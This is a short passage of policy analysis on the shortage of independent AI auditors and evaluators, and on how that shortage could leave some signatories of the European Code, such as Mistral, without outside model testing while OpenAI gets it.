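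The shortage of qualified people may be the most serious problem. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The group represents companies that would rather avoid audits, but there is other evidence of a shortage. METR was too busy to test GPT-5.5 even with early access, and Illinois auditors will need the same kind of expertise. If compliance work pays better than testing, some experts may spend 2028 reviewing safety frameworks instead of testing models. Guaranteed demand for audits could also draw more people into the field, though probably not by the first deadline.

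A shortage of evaluators would also weaken the European Code unevenly, because the Code lets signatories go ahead without a qualified evaluator if they can't find one. OpenAI would probably get several good replies to a public call, since evaluators want to work on the most capable models. Mistral might get none in the same 20 days. If so, only OpenAI's model would get an outside test, even though both companies had followed the Code.
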